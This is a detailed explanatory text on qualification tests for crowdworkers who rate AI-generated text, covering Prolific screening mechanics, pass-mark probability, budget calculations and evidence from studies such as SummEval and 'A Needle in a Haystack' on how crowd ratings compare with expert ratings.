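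Workers scored every story from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance to the title, common sense and interest. To pass, a worker had to give the human story an average of at least 3.5 and the trigram story an average of at most 2.0. Xie and colleagues left interest out of these averages because they considered it subjective.

Xie et al. first tried the test on seven colleagues. All came from countries where English is not the main language, yet they gave the human story 4.5 on average and the trigram story 1.4. Only 10 of 100 Mechanical Turk workers passed, although all 100 had approval rates of at least 97% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. Xie et al. found more reliable workers in the evening, US Eastern time.

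The test seems to have kept out careless workers. In the main study, the correlation between one worker's scores and the average of the other two ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, depending on the type of story and the quality they were scoring. Among university volunteers, who scored a different set of stories, the range was 0.32 to 0.73. But being able to tell a story from a jumble of words doesn't show that a worker can compare two competent stories. The main study required this kind of judgement, because it also compared GPT-3's stories with human ones, and the differences were small. On the short stories, workers gave GPT-3 an average of 4.43 for coherence and human authors 4.58.

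### Teaching before testing

People can fail a test because they misunderstood the instructions, so researchers usually teach before they test. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes free software that took workers on Mechanical Turk projects through a fixed sequence. They read the instructions, took a tutorial, sat an exam and then began the real task. The tutorial and the exam both used multiple-choice questions, but only the tutorial provided the answers.

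In an example from Ning and colleagues, a client writes 20 exam questions. Each candidate sees a random 10 of them and has three chances to score above 80%. Candidates learn how many mistakes they made and whether they passed, but not which answers were wrong, because they could use that information on the next attempt or share it with others. Retakes are fairer to people who were slow to understand the task, but they make it easier to pass by luck. A candidate with a 15% chance of passing each attempt has about a 39% chance of passing at least one of three.

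Crowdaq also showed clients how often candidates missed each question. When nearly everyone misses the same question, the answer key may be wrong or the instructions unclear, so the researcher should check both before rejecting anyone.

One Crowdaq client ran a pilot survey without an exam, asking whether pieces of text were grammatical and made sense, and found that more than 66% of the participants were "bad actors". Ning and colleagues explain that bots and people who click at random can easily get through a multiple-choice survey. They do not define "bad actor" or say how the client identified one, so the figure is a rough estimate from a single project. It is, however, consistent with the 90% failure rate that Xie and colleagues found on the same platform.

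Software can mark multiple-choice exams automatically, but recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In one Crowdaq example, the main task was to write difficult questions about a passage, but in the exam workers only had to pick out a good question that someone else had written. This difference matters more when raters in the main study have to find errors than when they choose between two chatbot answers, because a multiple-choice question can reveal a mistake that they would never have noticed on their own.

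### Setting the pass mark

Agreement among experts is a useful reference for the pass mark, since it makes little sense to demand more agreement from candidates than experts reach among themselves. Kasner and colleagues may have set a pass mark above expert agreement. They used the F1 score to measure agreement, which combines the share of the candidate's highlighted text that is also in the key with the share of the key that the candidate finds. If a candidate marks four errors, three of which are in the key, and the key contains five errors of similar length, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6 and the F1 score is 0.67.

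Seven of the authors annotated the same 12 texts, and their average agreement with one another was 0.444. Candidates had to score above 0.5 against the authors' annotations on five of these texts, which is higher than the authors' own average across all 12. The authors chose the five texts by hand, and these may have been clearer than the rest.

Fifty of the 230 candidates passed. The authors later checked a sample of 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in the main study, and judged only 49 of them fully correct. Some of the others may reflect the difficulty of the task, on which the authors often disagreed too. Either way, a researcher could not assume that annotations from workers who passed this strict-looking test were correct.

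Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had raters score summaries by people and by five language models from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness to the source, coherence and conciseness. In the qualification study, candidates scored 20 items that experts had already scored. Candidates passed if their scores had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts' scores on each of the four qualities. A candidate who could not judge faithfulness would fail even if she did well on the other three, whereas aimple average might have let her through. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 passed.

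Correlation does not detect constant differences between scores. A candidate who scored every summary exactly one point below the experts would still have a correlation of 1 with them. That is acceptable when a study compares summaries with one another, as this one did, but not when the scores are used to decide whether a summary is good enough to publish.

Some researchers assess a qualification test by reading the answers instead of giving a numerical mark. For the captions about app code, the researchers recruited Java programmers from Prolific's Domain Experts, asked each to annotate ten real samples, and checked the results by hand. They looked for relevant lines of code and correct ratings, and discarded work that was wrong or suspiciously fast. Of the 30 people who took the test, they invited 16 to continue. Prolific had already verified all 30 as experts, so relying on that label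 alone would have meant hiring many people whose work did not meet the study's standard.

A pass mark also has to leave enough people to do the work. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), candidates had to answer at least seven of ten background questions about a scientific paper correctly before they could judge video talks based on it. The researchers chose this mark to balance strictness with keeping enough annotators. They tested knowledge rather than judgement so that people would not rate a talk badly because they lacked the background to follow it.

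| Study | Test | Took it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score 20 items | 787 | 167 (21%) |
| Kasner and colleagues | Mark errors in 5 texts | 230 | 50 (22%) |
| Xie and colleagues | Score 7 stories | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* | Annotate 10 code samples | 30 | 16 (53%) |
| *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* | Answer 10 background questions | 35 | 24 (69%) |

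A low pass rate does not mean that the raters who passed are better. Xie and colleagues' test was probably the easiest in the table, but it had the lowest pass rate because so many of the people who took it were careless.

### How OpenAI chose its labellers in 2022

OpenAI's selection of contractors for InstructGPT relied on the researchers' judgement more than on a fixed mark. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates did four things:

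- They flagged sensitive texts, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- They wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

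The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. The question about topics and groups had no right answer. The researchers used it to assemble a team that could recognise sensitive material in many areas, because OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group.

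The researchers wrote the answer key for flagging and ranking, so the test favoured candidates who shared their views. A much stricter cut-off would have been hard to justify, since researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The contractors OpenAI hired agreed with one another about as often as those researchers did, and somewhat less often than the comparison group that took no test.

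The untested group also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on hiring people who shared the researchers' taste. That evidence is limited because both groups came from the same suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI, and may have had much else in common.

### Running the test on Prolific

A researcher can run her own test on Prolific in two ways. The built-in method, which Prolific calls custom screening, puts the test at the start of the main study. Candidates answer the questions in outside survey software, which sends them to the main task if they pass and to a closing page if they fail. According to *Finding the right participants*, Prolific's guide for programmers, people who fail return with a special completion code, and Prolific pays them automatically.

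On Prolific, the researcher has to set the number of screen-out slots, which is the maximum number of people who may fail the test. If she wants 40 raters and expects one candidate in five to pass, about 200 people will have to take the test, so she needs 160 slots. The study pauses when the slots run out, and Prolific refunds any she does not use.

Alternatively, the researcher can publish the test as a separate study, mark the answers, and make the main study visible only to people who passed. She can paste their Prolific IDs into an allowlist, which Prolific suggests for a single use, or save them as a participant group that she can invite again.

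Prolific advises researchers to choose a method based on their survey software. Custom screening needs an outside survey that can send people down different paths, so researchers who use Prolific's own survey tools should run two studies. For a test of judgement, how the answers are scored matters at least as much. Custom screening works only if software can score the answers immediately, so a researcher who wants to read them, as in the study of code captions, needs a separate test. A separate test also lets her look for faulty items before she turns anyone away. But some people who pass will not come back. Of the 50 who qualified for Kasner and colleagues' study, 45 took part in the main task.

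Prolific also advises researchers to disguise what they are screening for, such as by mixing the real question with others about poodles and electric toothbrushes. This is good advice for questions about personal facts, which people can misreport to get into a study. A skills test needs less disguise, since people can't work out the answers just from knowing that it is a test. Retakes are a bigger risk, and a researcher can prevent them by having Prolific put everyone who fails in a blocked group.

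Some qualifications should expire. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) describes a Prolific listening study whose screening included a headphone check. Listeners had to pass the screening again every hour, because the researchers were not prepared to assume that they would keep their headphones on and stay in a quiet room for longer than that.

### Paying candidates and working out a budget

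Prolific requires researchers to pay everyone who takes a screening test, including those who fail. With custom screening, the payment for failing is a fixed sum that the researcher cannot change after publishing the study. It may not exceed the reward for the full study, and the minimum is £0.10 ($0.14) for a screening that takes a minute or less.

That minimum suits a single question about the participant. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) paid £0.15 for a one-minute screening to find regular chatbot users and £0.75 for the five-minute main survey, both at a rate of £9 an hour. A test of judgement takes longer and costs more. Kasner and colleagues paid candidates an average of £9.58 an hour whether or not they passed, and £10.70 an hour for the main task.

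To plan the budget, the researcher estimates what share of candidates will pass and what share of those will take part in the main study:

candidates = raters needed / (pass rate × share who take part)

Suppose a researcher needs 40 raters, runs a separate 15-minute test, pays £9 an hour and expects 90% of those who pass to take part in the main study. Testing each candidate costs £2.25, before any platform fees.

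| Pass rate | Candidates | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | £200 |
| 20% | 223 | £502 |
| 10% | 445 | £1,001 |

If each rater then works for two hours at the same rate, the main study costs £720. The test adds about 70% to that cost at a 20% pass rate, which is close to what Liu and colleagues and Kasner and colleagues found.

The pass rate is hard to guess for a new test, so it makes sense to try the test on a small batch first. Researchers who have experience with a platform can estimate the rate more accurately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used earlier work on Prolific to predict that about 33% of participants would be excluded for failing screening or attention checks. The study aimed for 270 people, recruited 275 and excluded 83, or 30%.

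A researcher can save money by combining Prolific's two methods. She puts a few easy items at the start of the separate test and uses custom screening to end it there for anyone who misses them. If these items take three minutes and remove 111 of the 223 candidates, all of whom would have failed the whole test, she pays those 111 people £0.45 each and the other 112 the full £2.25, for a total of £302 instead of £502. She can save more by inviting the same raters to several batches of work, as the researchers did in the listening study. Each person who passed the screening could do up to eight rating jobs, so they opened only one screening place for every eight rating places.

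## What does passing a qualification study show about a rater?

A pass shows that someone gave enough of the expected answers on one occasion. What a client can conclude from it depends on the test's length, the pass mark and the mix of applicants.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Suppose 30% of applicants are good raters, who judge 90% of items correctly, and the other 70% are weak raters, who judge 60% correctly. On yes/no questions, 60% is only a little better than guessing. The client can tell the two groups apart only by their test results.

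The binomial formula gives the chance that a rater gets exactly k of n items right, if she has probability p of being right on each one:

P(k right out of n) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If the test has three items and the client requires a perfect score, a good rater passes with probability 0.9^3 = 0.73 and a weak one with probability 0.6^3 = 0.22. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 219 of the 300 good raters and 151 of the 700 weak ones pass, so only 59% of those admitted are good.

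Now suppose the test has ten items and the client requires nine. A rater can pass with nine right or with ten, so the two chances add up:

good rater: 10 × 0.9^9 × 0.1 + 0.9^10 = 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.736

weak rater: 10 × 0.6^9 × 0.4 + 0.6^10 = 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.046

Bayes' rule combines these chances with the share of good raters among the applicants:

P(good, given a pass) = (0.3 × 0.736) / (0.3 × 0.736 + 0.7 × 0.046) = 0.87

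87% of those admitted are good raters. Without a test, raters would judge 69% of items correctly on average. With the three-item test, those admitted would average about 78%, and with the ten-item test about 86%.

The same calculation works for other pass marks:

| Items right | Good raters who pass | Weak raters who pass | Good raters among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 22% | 59% |
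| 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% | 70% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 4.6% | 87% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.6% | 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 5.1% | 89% |

Researchers have used several of these pass marks. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) recruited Prolific workers to compare chatbot answers and required them to get more than 80% of ten examples right, which means at least nine. It admitted 21 people. *UniSumEval* (2024), which collected crowd judgements of summaries, accepted only workers who answered all ten questions of an English comprehension test correctly. *HPSv3* set the mark of 16 out of 20 for judging pictures.

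Requiring ten out of ten turns away almost two-thirds of the good raters. A longer test that requires at least 16 out of 20 lets the client keep nearly all the good raters and still admit few weak ones, though each candidate takes twice as long to test.

The result also depends on who applies. If only 10% of applicants were good, the nine-out-of-ten test would produce a panel that was 64% good instead of 87%. A platform filter that brings in better applicants therefore raises the share of good raters among those who pass the same test.

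Real applicants don't fall neatly into two groups, and short tests are poor at separating raters of similar accuracy. Someone who is right on 80% of items would pass the nine-out-of-ten test 38% of the time. Very strict pass marks can reject accurate raters. *RiskCueBench* (2026), in which workers labelled videos of dangers such as arson, had candidates judge 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the category labels. If each video had one such label, candidates had to match the experts on all 50. A rater who is right 90% of the time would do that about once in 200 attempts, and one who is right 99% of the time would do it only 61% of the time.

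### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the answer key is right, that the test items resemble those in the main study, that raters try as hard afterwards as they did during the test, and that nobody had help, whether from a friend or a chatbot.

Errors in the answer key mostly hurt good raters. If the questions are yes/no and the key to the ten-item test has one wrong answer, a good rater's chance of getting the nine out of ten needed to pass falls from 74% to 43%. With two wrong answers, it falls to 9%, and only 59% of the raters admitted are good, which is no better than with the three-item test.

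Most workers can fail a test whose items do not resemble the main judgement. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to score English translations of German text from 0 to 100, comparing each with a reference translation. Some workers read the translations and others heard them in a synthetic voice. About a fifth of the items were checks, either exact repeats or copies damaged by random word substitutions. Workers counted as reliable if they marked the damaged copies down by significantly more than their scores varied between repeats. Only 42 of the 225 readers and 48 of the 242 listeners met this criterion.

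The criterion worked like a pass mark, although the checks were part of the paid task and not a qualification study. The workers who met it had shown that they were fairly consistent and could notice random words in a sentence, but they still ranked the human translation below all nine machine translation systems, whether they read the translations or heard them. Haq and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations and penalise human translators for departing from the reference. The task may also have contributed, since anyone who scores a translation against a reference, however reliable they are, will tend to mark down a good translator who chose different words.

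### Two hundred workers, twelve passes

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on what passing shows about a rater. The researchers wanted to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries. They started with 200 US workers who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification task began with training. Workers read definitions of six qualities, such as faithfulness to the article and freedom from repetition, studied examples, and described the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries with a yes or no for each quality, 18 answers in all. Zhang and colleagues had written the answer key themselves and allowed at most one mistake. The task also included an attention check, which 62 of the 200 workers failed despite their excellent records. Eight workers got everything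 right and 18 made one mistake, so 26 passed.

Those 26 were invited to an endurance task of about an hour. For each of ten articles, workers scored four summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured what was important. Anyone who finished was accepted, whatever scores they gave. Seven people never completed the first article and seven more dropped out later, which left 12. This stage therefore selected for willingness to keep working and did not test accuracy.

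One of the 12 apparently stopped reading the articles after qualifying with at most one mistake in 18 answers. This worker submitted most of the articles in less time than it would take to read them at 130 words a minute. Because 130 words a minute is slow for silent reading, the timing alone proves little, but this worker also agreed with the others much less than they agreed among themselves. Removing this worker raised Krippendorff's alpha for the group from 0.396 to 0.454.

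The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. It was cheap partly because pay was low. The qualification task paid $1, or $2 an hour according to the paper's cost table.

Zhang and colleagues then had the 12 workers compare machine-written summaries with a reference summary, in 30 sets of four. The workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's information was also in the reference, and how much of the reference's information was in the summary. Eight of the 12 finished within a week, with an alpha of 0.534. Alpha was only 0.080, barely better than chance, among 276 workers who met the same platform filters but had taken no test.

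Selection may not explain the whole gap. Each of the eight completed all 30 sets, while the untested workers did about two each and had little time to develop a consistent way of using the scale. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the screening found people who would rate similarly to one another.

A client can also collect everyone's answers first and discard the bad ones later. Zhang and colleagues tried this with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical method that estimates each worker's trustworthiness from the pattern of answers. Their loosest threshold kept 19% of the 276 workers and raised alpha to 0.380. The strictest raised it to 0.754, higher than for the tested workers, but left only 18 of the 30 sets with any answers, from an average of 1.2 workers each. The rise in alpha is also weak evidence, because a method that keeps workers whose answers fit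 together will leave a group that agrees.

Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch reached an alpha of 0.513, almost the same as the tested group. Zhang and colleagues put the cost per worker on this job at $27 for their own recruits, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE. The $27 seems to exclude the cost of finding each recruit, which was higher than that. A client with a single job might have spent less by using CloudResearch's ready-made list.

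The figures so far describe agreement. To measure correctness, Zhang and colleagues had experts redo a sample of 50 judgements. They took each group's middle score for each item and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores put the items in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Scores from | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Correlation with experts | 95% interval |
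|---|---|---|---|
| Tested workers | 0.534 | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.513 | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| Untested workers, filtered with MACE | 0.380 | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

The intervals in the table are too wide to prove that the tested workers agreed on the wrong answers. The published interval for these workers includes both a correlation of 0.6, which would be respectable, and one of −0.6, which would be disastrous. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their method does not guarantee correctness, and they recommend adding a separate check for it.

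There is also a problem with the figures, whose intervals are as wide as one would expect from ten judgements, not 50. The paper's appendix prints the scores for all 50. Recalculating from these gives a weak correlation between the tested workers' scores and the experts', about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. GPT-4's correlation with the experts is strong, at 0.84, which matches the published result.

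Some of the tested workers' scores are hard to explain. One reference summary reported that two red panda cubs had been born at a wildlife park "on the Isle of Man", and the machine's summary was identical except that it had "in the Isle of Man". The experts gave 5 for how much of the reference was in the summary, and the tested workers gave 2. Another reference was about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the machine's summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The experts gave 1 for how much of the summary was in the reference, and the tested workers gave 5. People who had just passed a demanding test would not normally make such mistakes. They may have misunderstood the scale, or someone may have matched the scores to the wrong questions. Either would lower the workers' correlation with the experts without lowering their agreement with each other.

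By the arithmetic above, a test that required 17 correct answers out of 18 should have produced a panel made up almost entirely of good raters. But the test asked yes/no questions about an article and its summary, while the later job used a five-point scale to compare two summaries. The high alpha shows that the workers were consistent on the new task, but it is not known whether they were also right.

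### Do people who pass give more correct answers?

Other studies have checked the answers of workers who passed a qualification test against known correct answers, though none used AI-written text. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, gave Mechanical Turk workers two jobs with photographs of cattle. In the easy job, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane that appears when a cow is about to calve. In the hard job, they decided whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the picture. Each job had its own qualification test, and the researchers supplied the correct answers.

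| Workers | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Amazon's Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Passed the easy test (8 of 10) | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test (5 of 7) | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The percentages are for labels that combined three workers' answers. On the easy job, 81% of the pictures had no membrane, so a worker who always answered "no" would have scored 81%, which left little room for better workers to score higher. On the hard job, people who passed either test did clearly better than people who took no test, and the Masters did worst.

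People who passed the hard test also did best on the easy job, even though its questions were different. Morinaga and colleagues suspect that the tests measured diligence as much as any particular skill. If so, passing may predict performance on related tasks better than one would expect, but it is weaker evidence that a rater has the specific ability the client needs. The differences were statistically significant when the researchers compared labels, but each tested group had only 16 to 26 people, so two or three unusually good or bad workers could have shifted a group's result.

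A larger experiment found that screening affected agreement more than correctness. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, assigned workers to ten conditions, with about 40 people per condition for each task. Some conditions had no screening, and some used the ordinary approval filter. Others required workers to pass a reading test, a training exercise with its own test, or both. The workers estimated how many people were in a picture, rated the mood of tweets, and picked the odd word out of a list. Mitra and colleagues measured agreement by how often each worker matched the crowd's most common answer, and correctness by how often each worker matched a reference answer.

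Screening and training helped workers match both the crowd and the reference answers. But for the same 59,375 answers, chi-squared, a statistic that grows as the conditions differ more, was 389 for matching the crowd and 149 for matching the reference. For the pictures alone, where the right answer was least debatable, it was 346 and 47. Part of the gap may come from the bonuses, because half of the conditions paid workers extra for matching the majority. The reference for the odd-word task was also doubtful, because a computer program had chosen the odd word. Even so, a client who judged a screening method only by agreement with the crowd would have overestimated how much it improved the answers.

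A test score is also a weak guide to who will do best among people with similar scores. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers took a qualification test and then looked for faults in computer code. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between their test scores and their number of correct answers was 0.13. If two workers differed on both measures, the one with the better test score also had more correct answers about 57% of the time. Test scores were still a better guide than a worker's profession. The groups that differed significantly had scores ranging from 60% to 100%. If people with lower scores could not take part, the correlation may understate how useful the test was for excluding them.

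None of these comparisons shows how much worse the rejected candidates would have been, which is the main thing a qualification study should establish. An untested group is a poor substitute for the rejected group because it includes people who would have passed. No published study seems to have had rejected and admitted candidates rate the same AI-written texts and scored both groups against an expert key. Clients have little reason to run one, since they would have to pay for ratings they expect to throw away.

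Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, tested a screening task for work much simpler than rating AI outputs. Workers resized a picture of a card on the screen until it matched a real bank card, which took nine seconds on average. Everyone then went on to the main task of clicking or tapping targets, however badly they had done, so the researchers could measure the effect of including people who had failed. The more of them they included, the less well the results fitted the standard formulas for how quickly and accurately people hit a target. How carefully people resized the card therefore predicted how they would behave later. Moving a mouse carefully is very different from spotting a false claim, but the same design would work for rating chatbot answers.

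### What happens after the pass

During a qualification study, people know that getting the work depends on their answers. Once they qualify, they usually earn more per hour by working faster.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model to state how sure it was of its claims, for example by giving a 75% chance that a certain book was the right one. They needed people to answer trivia questions using the model's paragraphs. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed the first round of screening. The researchers later dropped five people who had a perfect score on an hour-long test, because their agreement with Claude, Anthropic's language model, fell below a kappa of 0.40.

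A perfect score over an hour is much stronger evidence than three or ten correct answers, but it still did not guarantee good work later. The evidence that these five raters became careless is indirect, because they were judged against a language model, Claude, which may itself have been wrong. Removing raters for disagreeing with a model also makes the remaining panel less independent of such models, which matters if the panel is meant to check them.

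Most workers who pass a qualification test can still be careless in the paid work that follows. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), crowdworkers marked errors in machine-written summaries. They first took a seven-question test, using sentences on which earlier raters had agreed unanimously. The researchers then opened a round of paid work and found that most workers in it were careless and trying to collect payments as fast as possible. They gave access to later rounds only to workers who passed most of the alertness tests, did not rush and rarely disagreed with the majority. One of these workers later "turned rogue", submitting very inaccurate labels much too quickly, and lost his qualification. The researchers removed his labels, which left some summaries with two raters instead of three. They judged accuracy by agreement with the majority, so his labels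 are good evidence that he had stopped trying, but weaker evidence that the other raters were right.

Over longer periods, however, most workers seem to be very steady. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers, some of them for months, as they described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 question-writing tasks, average accuracy was 88.4% at the start and 87.5% at the end. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the overall average.

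Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers do only the minimum required. They told some people that they had to score at least 70% on hidden checks, told others that they had to score at least 96%, and gave others no figure. Accuracy was about 94% in every group. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

This evidence is limited to picture tasks in which most errors were easy to see, and it leaves out anyone who gave up early. In the long-term data, "accurate" usually meant that other workers had approved the answer. Still, the evidence suggests a way to reconcile the steady workers with the careless ones in the summary studies. Hata and colleagues based their predictions on ordinary paid work, in which five question-writing tasks contained 70 questions and answers. A ten-item test is a much smaller sample, taken when the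 candidate has the most reason to be careful. The first batch of real work may therefore be a better guide to later work than the qualification test.

Some researchers now treat a pass as temporary. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 people labelled the sentiment of online comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. They needed a kappa of at least 0.65 to start, and all 14 reached it. During the main study, 2% of the comments were gold items. Anyone who fell below the required agreement had to stop, retrain on the kinds of comment that had caused trouble, and qualify again. The researchers also reviewed the affected batches.

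This arrangement is slow to detect a drop in accuracy. A rater whose accuracy had fallen to 60% would score below nine on ten gold items about 95% of the time, but with gold items making up only 2% of the comments, she would label around 500 comments before she had seen ten gold items. Two people labelled every comment independently and a senior colleague settled their disagreements, so many of her mistakes would have been caught sooner, but any that her partner also made would have gone through.

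## Do crowd ratings of machine-written text match expert ratings?

In the best-documented comparison, crowd and expert ratings of the same news summaries showed almost no agreement. The ratings come from SummEval, a collection that researchers use to check automatic measures of summary quality.

### Two panels, 1,600 summaries

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected summaries of each from 16 automatic systems. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

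- Coherence: do the sentences build into an organised whole?
- Consistency: does the article support everything in the summary?
- Fluency: are the individual sentences well written?
- Relevance: does the summary keep the important content and leave out the rest?

The workers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour. The task requirement was very strict, but the approval threshold was below the 99% at which Kummerfeld saw results improve. The hiring criteria did not test whether a worker could judge a summary. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

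For each summary, Fabbri and colleagues averaged the crowdworkers' scores and the experts' scores separately, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation was close to 0, so a summary's crowd score was almost no help in predicting its expert score.

In one of their examples, several systems had summarised a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave one accurate, well-written summary 5.0 on every measure, while the crowd's averages ran from 3.4 to 3.8. Another summary included the claim that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowd gave it 3.4. In a third, the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Because this was clumsy but true, the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

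The crowd workers' agreement with one another would not have revealed a problem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the workers and only 0.41 among the experts after their first round of scoring. The experts then reviewed any scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, this time with the others' scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues encouraged them to stay critical, but acknowledged that seeing the scores could pull people towards the average. The experts' 0.71 therefore can't be fairly compared with the workers' 0.49, because the workers scored alone.

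Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert scores when they tested automatic measures, because of "possible quality problems" with the crowd scores. Others have done the same. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the two panels' averages against each other, found them unrelated, and justified trusting the experts partly by their improved agreement after a second round. That is a weak reason, because comparing notes can correct slips but can also spread one expert's opinion to the other two. The guard examples are a better reason, since any reader can see that catching an incident on a manhole cover makes no sense, though Fabbri and colleagues chose those examples by hand.

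### What the crowd's scores varied with

The obvious explanation is that the workers were clicking at random. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan showed that they were not. She compared both panels with an LLM judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and also compared the human raters with one another. These are the correlations:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
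|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The workers predicted one another's ratings at 0.62, which they could not have done if they had ticked boxes at random. They were responding to something in similar ways.

The three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either. Narayanan also ran six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. As the model grew, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with some dips, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

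To find out where the crowd's scores did vary, she used eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in a set of scores that goes with a particular factor. Suppose a rater scores two systems' summaries of two articles:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| **System B** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the overall mean of 3.5:

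1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 5

We can find the system's part of the variation by replacing each score with its system's mean (4, 4, 3, 3) and repeating the sum. Each value is then 0.5 away from 3.5, so the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and η² for the system is 1/5 = 0.2. If we use the articles' means instead, each value is 1 away from 3.5, so the sum is 4 and η² for the article is 4/5 = 0.8. This rater does prefer system A, but most of the variation in her scores depends on which article she was reading about.

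Even random scores give an η² slightly above 0, because the means of random groups differ a little by luck. The expected value is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of scores minus one. For SummEval's 16 systems that is 15/1,599, or 0.009, and for its 100 articles it is 99/1,599, or 0.062. The table gives the range across the four qualities:

| Scores from | η² by system | η² by article |
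|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Crowd | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.109 to 0.155 |
| Experts | 0.179 to 0.339 | 0.054 to 0.232 |
| LLM judge | 0.323 to 0.449 | 0.128 to 0.178 |

The crowd's scores varied with the article but did not detectably differ between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so a ranking of the systems based on those scores would have reflected noise. The experts, however, saw large differences in quality, with average coherence scores ranging from 4.18 for the best system to 2.28 for the worst.

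A reliability check would have missed this problem, because Narayanan estimated the reliability of the crowd's averages at about 0.83, within the experts' range of 0.71 to 0.96. Eta squared (η²) reveals it and can be calculated from existing ratings, provided that whoever collected them recorded which system produced each text. If raters' scores show no difference between systems that are known to differ, the scores can't be used to rank them. But a difference doesn't prove that the scores are valid, since raters may be responding to the wrong thing, such as length. Narayanan's judge did respond to length, although removing its effect lowered the judge's average η² only from 0.395 to 0.369.

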